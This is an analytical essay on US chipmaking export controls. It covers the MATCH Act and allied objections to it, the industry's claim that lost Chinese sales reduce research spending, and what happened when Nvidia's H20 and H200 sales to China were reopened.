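An exemption removes companies' reason to design out American technology only while they expect it to last. BIS can withdraw it, and in 2026 members of Congress proposed making it conditional on allies adopting stricter controls.

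### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and three colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The bill would give allied countries that make chipmaking equipment 150 days to match American controls, in the following steps:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments would list the equipment and the Chinese plants to be controlled, while American diplomats asked allies to adopt the same restrictions.
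2. Within 150 days, the departments would certify for each ally either that it had adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy had failed.
3. Where diplomacy had failed, Commerce would have to apply American controls to that country's equipment itself.

This fallback combines the foreign direct product rule, including its presumption about chips, with a de minimis threshold of zero. Commerce could also act indirectly by restricting how foreign companies use essential American components. For example, it could forbid ASML from putting a laser from San Diego into a machine bound for China.

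The U.S. Senate bill would restrict sales of all immersion DUV machines and several kinds of etching and deposition tools to anywhere in China. It would exempt existing plants owned by companies from outside China and the other countries of concern, which would protect Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories. The bill would also restrict almost any American-linked item bound for Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, for SMIC, YMTC, Huawei and certain other named companies, or for any Chinese toolmaker.

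Allies would also have to restrict servicing, which the bill defines to include repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers in Chinese chip plants full time to adjust machines and replace parts. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to stop working within a year without this help. ChinaTalk itself is more cautious, because many of the engineers are Chinese local hires who could go to work for the chipmakers. Replacement parts would be harder to find, though a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply light sources. If it did, the servicing limits would themselves cause some design-out, because Chinese lasers would replace American and Japanese ones.

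A week after the Senate bill appeared, Representative Baumgartner of Washington State offered a milder text in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It differs from the Senate bill in several important ways, although ChinaTalk calls the two chambers' versions identical in substance.

| Provision | Senate bill, April 13 | House substitute, April 20 |
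|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Servicing of listed Chinese plants | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The U.S. House text also lists components that Commerce should consider as chokepoints, including DUV light sources and the radio-frequency power generators that many etching tools use to create plasma. If allies did not match American controls, Commerce could remove their existing exemptions, among other measures.

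In July, supporters moved to attach the MATCH Act and two other export control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the move greatly improved the Act's chances. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, and Scott's approval was the last one needed, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

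As of December 5, 2026, the Act was not law. Congressional leaders hoped for a final vote on the defence bill before the holiday recess. Faisal reports that negotiators had kept the 150-day deadline but softened the limits on servicing, so that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China. That is close to the House's April substitute. The effect of this requirement would depend on how readily Commerce granted permission.

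### Allied objections and the sponsors' reply

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's extraterritorial reach. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry told Politico such measures were "unacceptable between partners" because each country should set its own export rules. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, who had lobbied against the bill in Washington in June, told the Dutch parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He also warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. Members of parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the United States risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

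The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, similarly said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation. According to Yeh (2026), in the Chinese-language *US Congress Pushes MATCH Act to Widen Chip Equipment Ban*, European officials complained to the White House about the MATCH Act, and it replied that the bill was Congress's own initiative. The bill would put the same pressure on Japan, affecting Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon. Like the Netherlands, Japan still lets its companies service machines in China that it would no longer let them sell there.

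*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. ASML's sales were €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a one-fifth Chinese share of annual sales would be about €9.4 billion, so losing $9 billion would mean losing most of its Chinese business. JPMorgan expects a smaller loss, 10 percent of ASML's 2028 revenue, according to Yeh.

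ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limits on sales would only make Chinese competitors build their own machines faster. He had seemed less worried in July 2024, when he told investors that ASML's forecasts depended on worldwide demand for wafers, and that it did not matter which country produced them. The two statements are compatible if Chinese plants can keep producing wafers without ASML. If they cannot, production should move to other countries, where chipmakers would buy ASML's machines. China's own immersion DUV machine is still in testing, so Dassen's warning is more plausible for the longer term than for the next few years.

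According to Yeh, Ricketts replies that keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to hold back its domestic chip industry. The U.S. Senate bill also cites fairness, with a "level global playing field" for American and allied companies among its stated aims. It describes a diplomatic agreement as the best and most sustainable outcome and calls for incentives to encourage one.

Allied governments have resisted extraterritorial controls before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to carry on, and the United States withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk doubts the MATCH Act would provoke as strong a reaction, because European leaders considered the pipeline important to their energy security, whereas the Act threatens the revenue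 of particular companies. The United States has also been negotiating over chip equipment for years.

Whether the Act would give ASML a reason to remove American technology depends largely on the Dutch government. If the Netherlands adopts matching controls, ASML's machines will need a Dutch licence wherever their parts come from, so a redesign will gain the company nothing. If the Netherlands refuses, the American technology in the machines becomes the legal basis for blocking their sale. ASML would then have a reason to remove it, but would need lasers from another supplier and chips made without American equipment. If the final law expired after five years, as the House substitute would have, a redesign might be ready only shortly before ASML stopped needing it.

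## Should the risk of losing customers lead to narrower controls or to wider ones?

If American companies lose Chinese customers to foreign rivals, the United States can respond by letting its own companies sell again or by stopping the rivals from selling. The American chip industry has asked for both, using the same argument about sales and research.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), whose members earn more than 99 percent of American chip companies' revenue, set out that argument in comments to BIS on the October 2022 controls:

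1. Controls keep American companies out of part of their largest market. China provided 36 percent of American chip revenue in 2021.
2. The companies pay for research out of sales, so they have less to spend on it.
3. Companies outside the controls make the sales instead and put the income into their own research, which eventually lets them outcompete the Americans.

The Chinese customer meanwhile gets the technology anyway. The association added that many foreign companies avoid American brands even for products that need no licence, because they cannot be sure what the rules cover. It thought this avoidance might cost more than the rules themselves, but gave no figures. In March 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) reported that customers around the world were turning to non-American chip suppliers. It asked the Commerce Department to find out how far foreign companies had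 designed out American technology, which the industry still had no measurement of after more than two years of warnings.

### From lost sales to lost research

The best evidence for the first step comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study of American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to US export controls. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some the controls did not cover, and the study found no sign that they replaced them with new customers at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing fell, and their shares lost a combined $130 billion in value. The $130 billion reflects the losses investors expected from the controls, which may differ from the companies' actual losses.

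For the second step there is mainly a model. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, a 2025 paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimates what would happen if American chipmakers lost every sale in China. In 2024 they earned about $318 billion worldwide, including $76.7 billion from China, and spent 17.7 percent of revenue on research. The model multiplies the two:

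lost research = 0.177 × $76.7 billion ≈ $13.6 billion

That is about 24 percent of the $56.2 billion the industry spent on research that year. The model assumes that research is always the same share of revenue, so a company that loses 24 percent of its revenue cuts its research spending by 24 percent. ITIF considers this cautious, because companies whose revenue falls usually cut the share as well. But companies can also protect research by paying less to shareholders. In the three months to October 2026, Nvidia alone returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about twice the annual loss in research spending that the model estimates for the whole industry.

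The controls now in force also fall far short of closing the Chinese market to American chipmakers completely. In ITIF's mildest scenario, restrictions on listed Chinese companies cost American chipmakers 10 percent of their Chinese revenue, and their research spending falls by about $1.4 billion, or 2.4 percent.

ITIF's model gives less cause for alarm about the third step than the industry's comments do. ITIF assumes that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule, so rivals can take all the lost sales. It divides these sales among countries according to their existing market shares. Chinese companies gain only $9.1 billion in the first year, while companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan gain $62.3 billion. The loss would be serious for American companies, but most of the money would go to friendly economies and help pay for research there.

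### The toolmakers' Chinese sales

The American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA both expected the October 2022 controls to reduce their revenue in 2023, Lam by $2 billion to $2.5 billion and KLA by $600 million to $900 million. But Allen found that the three big American toolmakers' revenue from China kept growing faster than their revenue elsewhere through 2024. The controls may have reduced their sales of advanced machines, but Chinese plants bought so much older equipment that the toolmakers' total revenue from China rose.

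Allen attributes this to stockpiling, which the US government had encouraged by announcing that it would update the controls every year. He reports in a CSIS paper that in July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors to expect lower Chinese demand because customers were struggling to absorb the machines and spare parts they already had. A Lam executive described similar stockpiling that August. Many of the machines were probably not yet installed.

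Later results fit this explanation. Between the 2024 and 2025 financial years, China's share of revenue fell from 37 to 30 percent at Applied Materials, from 42 to 34 percent at Lam and from 43 to 33 percent at KLA, according to the companies' annual reports. Lam's revenue from China stayed at about $6.3 billion while its revenue from elsewhere grew by roughly 40 percent. The pattern Allen found had ended, at least for the time being.

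The companies did not shrink when the Chinese boom ended. Kwon's Korean-language *Applied Posts Record Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $10.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Applied Materials' revenue rose 21 percent to a record $34.45 billion in its 2026 financial year. In the final quarter it rose 53 percent, which Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026) attributes to demand from AI. A toolmaker can lose Chinese sales and still have more money for research every year as long as chipmakers elsewhere are building plants, so the industry's argument would be much stronger in a slump.

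### Fewer controls or equal controls

In its 2023 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association first asked BIS to persuade allies to adopt similar controls. If that failed, it wanted BIS to license American sales for civilian uses wherever foreign companies could readily supply enough substitutes of similar quality. A year later, the association (2024) complained that foreign competitors could still sell to customers that American companies were barred from supplying. Even allies that had adopted similar lists of controlled products had not copied the American restrictions on particular users and uses.

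Equal controls and fewer controls would both remove this disadvantage, but they have opposite effects on Chinese substitution. Suppose a Chinese plant wants $100 million of etching machines and would normally split the order evenly between an American and a Japanese supplier. Under a US-only control, the Japanese company can take the whole order. Lifting the control gives the American company its half back. If Japan matches the control instead, the American company still sells nothing, and a Chinese toolmaker can compete for the full $100 million without foreign rivals. Equal controls may be fairer to American companies, and they make it harder for China to get the machines, but they also give China the strongest reason to build its own.

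The association explained in its 2024 comments why it expects wide controls to be especially costly. Controls on only the most advanced products leave Chinese suppliers a small, technically difficult market that few investors will pay to enter. Controls on older technology open a much larger market, in which suppliers can earn money and gain experience with easier products. As evidence, the association cited a count in which Chinese toolmakers won 47 percent of equipment tenders from Chinese chip factories in the first eight months of 2023. Estimates of their share by value for the same year were only 10 to 15 percent, so the tenders they won were probably small, or the sample was unrepresentative.

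The argument is sound in principle but weaker in practice, because China requires new plants to buy at least half their equipment from domestic toolmakers. Narrower US controls would let American companies compete only for the rest.

### How BIS answered the warnings

In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied to 43 relevant comments on the October 2022 controls, many of which warned about foreign firms designing out American technology. BIS did not dispute that controls could lead companies to replace American products, but said it had focused the rules on capabilities with military importance and had tried to limit side effects. It said its licensing officers would now consider how easily a buyer could replace a controlled item, and companies in allied countries would get general permissions to help them adjust. As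 in 2008, BIS did not estimate how much business American companies might lose.

Commenters also raised foreign availability, the existence of comparable products outside US control. Congress had stated in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that unilateral controls are less effective on items widely available abroad, and commenters urged BIS to secure allies' agreement before acting. BIS replied that the law allowed it to act sooner when national security required, and that it was still seeking agreement. It invited further comments on how foreign availability had changed since October 2022.

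Foreign availability can also be a reason to widen a control. One commenter pointed out that BIS had restricted machines that deposit cobalt by electroplating but had overlooked electroless plating, which does a similar job without an electric current. The commenter also noted that foreign manufacturers might be able to supply such equipment. BIS added electroless plating to the list, which closed off a way around the control, at least where US law applies.

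### Nvidia and Huawei

Until November 2026, the best-known opponent of the controls was Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI processors. Huang argued that keeping Nvidia out of China would give the market to Huawei, which designs its own Ascend line of AI chips. In June 2025 he told CNBC that if American companies stayed away, Huawei could supply China and everyone else. Programmers write much of their AI software for Nvidia's chips, which makes it hard for customers to switch. If Chinese programmers had to write for Huawei's chips instead, Huawei could eventually offer foreign customers a complete alternative.

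Huang made a similar case in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia announced his resignation on November 12.

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, twice that of a year earlier, and about 2 percent of it came from China. Operating expenses, which include research, rose by 57 percent. These figures do not support the claim that losing China leaves an American company short of research money. Demand for AI processors is so strong that Nvidia can sell to other customers much of what it cannot sell to China. Makers of ordinary chips for cars and appliances do not have such strong demand, so Nvidia's results are weak evidence of how losing China would affect them.

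However, Huang's point about Huawei does not depend on Nvidia losing money, because Huawei gains if Chinese customers have no other supplier. Huawei has also compensated for its weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its 2025 CloudMatrix system uses 384 chips to do work for which Nvidia's comparable system uses 72, though it consumes far more electricity.

The main limit on Huawei is how many chips it can make. Chris McGuire, a former US official at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and about 2 percent as much in 2027. SMIC, which makes Huawei's most advanced chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. If McGuire is right, chip controls give Huawei customers that it mostly cannot supply because of the equipment controls. Relaxing the equipment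 controls while keeping the chip controls would then help Huawei most.

### What happened when sales reopened

In 2025 and 2026 the United States twice allowed Nvidia to resume sales it had blocked, which offers a rough test of whether easing controls brings customers back.

Nvidia designed the H20, a reduced version of its AI processors, to comply with earlier controls. It sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter to April 2025, before the US government began requiring licences for the chip. In July the government said it would grant them. Within weeks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were about $50 million, 99 percent less than in the quarter to April. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said that large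 orders had not arrived because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Shipments were to pass through the United States so that the US government could collect a 25 percent tariff. This time the customers wanted the product. Reuters reported that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, at around $27,000 each. But in January 2026 Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that the chips were not permitted. Later that month the Chinese government approved a first batch of several hundred thousand.

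Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). At the reported price, that would be about 90,000 H200s, less than a fifth of a quarter's worth of the reported orders. On November 17, a day after new US export rules appeared, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips. She left Chinese data centres out of the company's next forecast. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, so the halt is not evidence that either government was responsible.

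The two episodes show that Chinese companies still want good American chips but that Washington no longer decides alone whether they can have them. Beijing's discouragement and the available Chinese alternatives were enough to end most H20 sales. The H200 was harder to replace, and some sales returned, but both governments were restricting the trade, so the total understates what customers would have bought. Neither case shows what would have happened without the earlier controls. Beijing might eventually have limited Nvidia's sales anyway to protect Huawei, or it might have seen less need to if the United States had not already cut off supplies.

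### The case against half measures

Allen, who supports the controls, argues that no US policy would persuade China to stop trying to replace American chipmaking equipment, so the United States should try to make the effort as expensive and complicated as possible. He asks readers to imagine the United States offering China unlimited nuclear submarines. China would buy them, copy them and keep supporting its own shipyards, because it could never trust the offer to last. American companies would have more revenue for research, but China would gain more from studying the submarines.

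The comparison with nuclear submarines works better for governments than for companies. China's navy, which answers to the state, is the only possible Chinese buyer of one. Chipmakers have to produce chips that customers will buy, and for years they preferred foreign machines to subsidised Chinese ones. Even if American policy cannot change Beijing's aim, it may still affect how many customers Chinese toolmakers get and how soon.

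Allen's second argument is that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. Under a partial control, Chinese companies learn that they need other suppliers, and American companies may move production abroad, but China can still buy much of what it needs. The stockpiling before 2024 is an example. The United States announced yearly updates, which warned Chinese chipmakers that more controls were coming, and then sold them equipment to prepare.

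However, Allen's own figures show that partial controls avoided one large cost. American toolmakers kept earning billions of dollars a year in China because the controls did not cover most older equipment. A ban on that equipment would put the revenue at risk, so partial controls cannot already have brought nearly all the costs. Allen's claim is more convincing where partial controls let a Japanese or Dutch company sell what an American one cannot, because the United States then loses the sale and China still gets the machine.

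Critics can accept that China's goal is fixed and still prefer narrow controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association's argument about older technology is about how fast China progresses, which depends on customers and revenue as well as government will. Wider controls also need allied cooperation. If allies refuse and the United States enforces the controls through American parts, allied companies have a reason to remove those parts. The United States lifted its restriction on the H20 but could not bring back the sales. Supporters can reasonably conclude from this that relaxing existing controls would recover little, while critics see a reason to be careful about imposing new ones, especially on products that Chinese companies can already replace.
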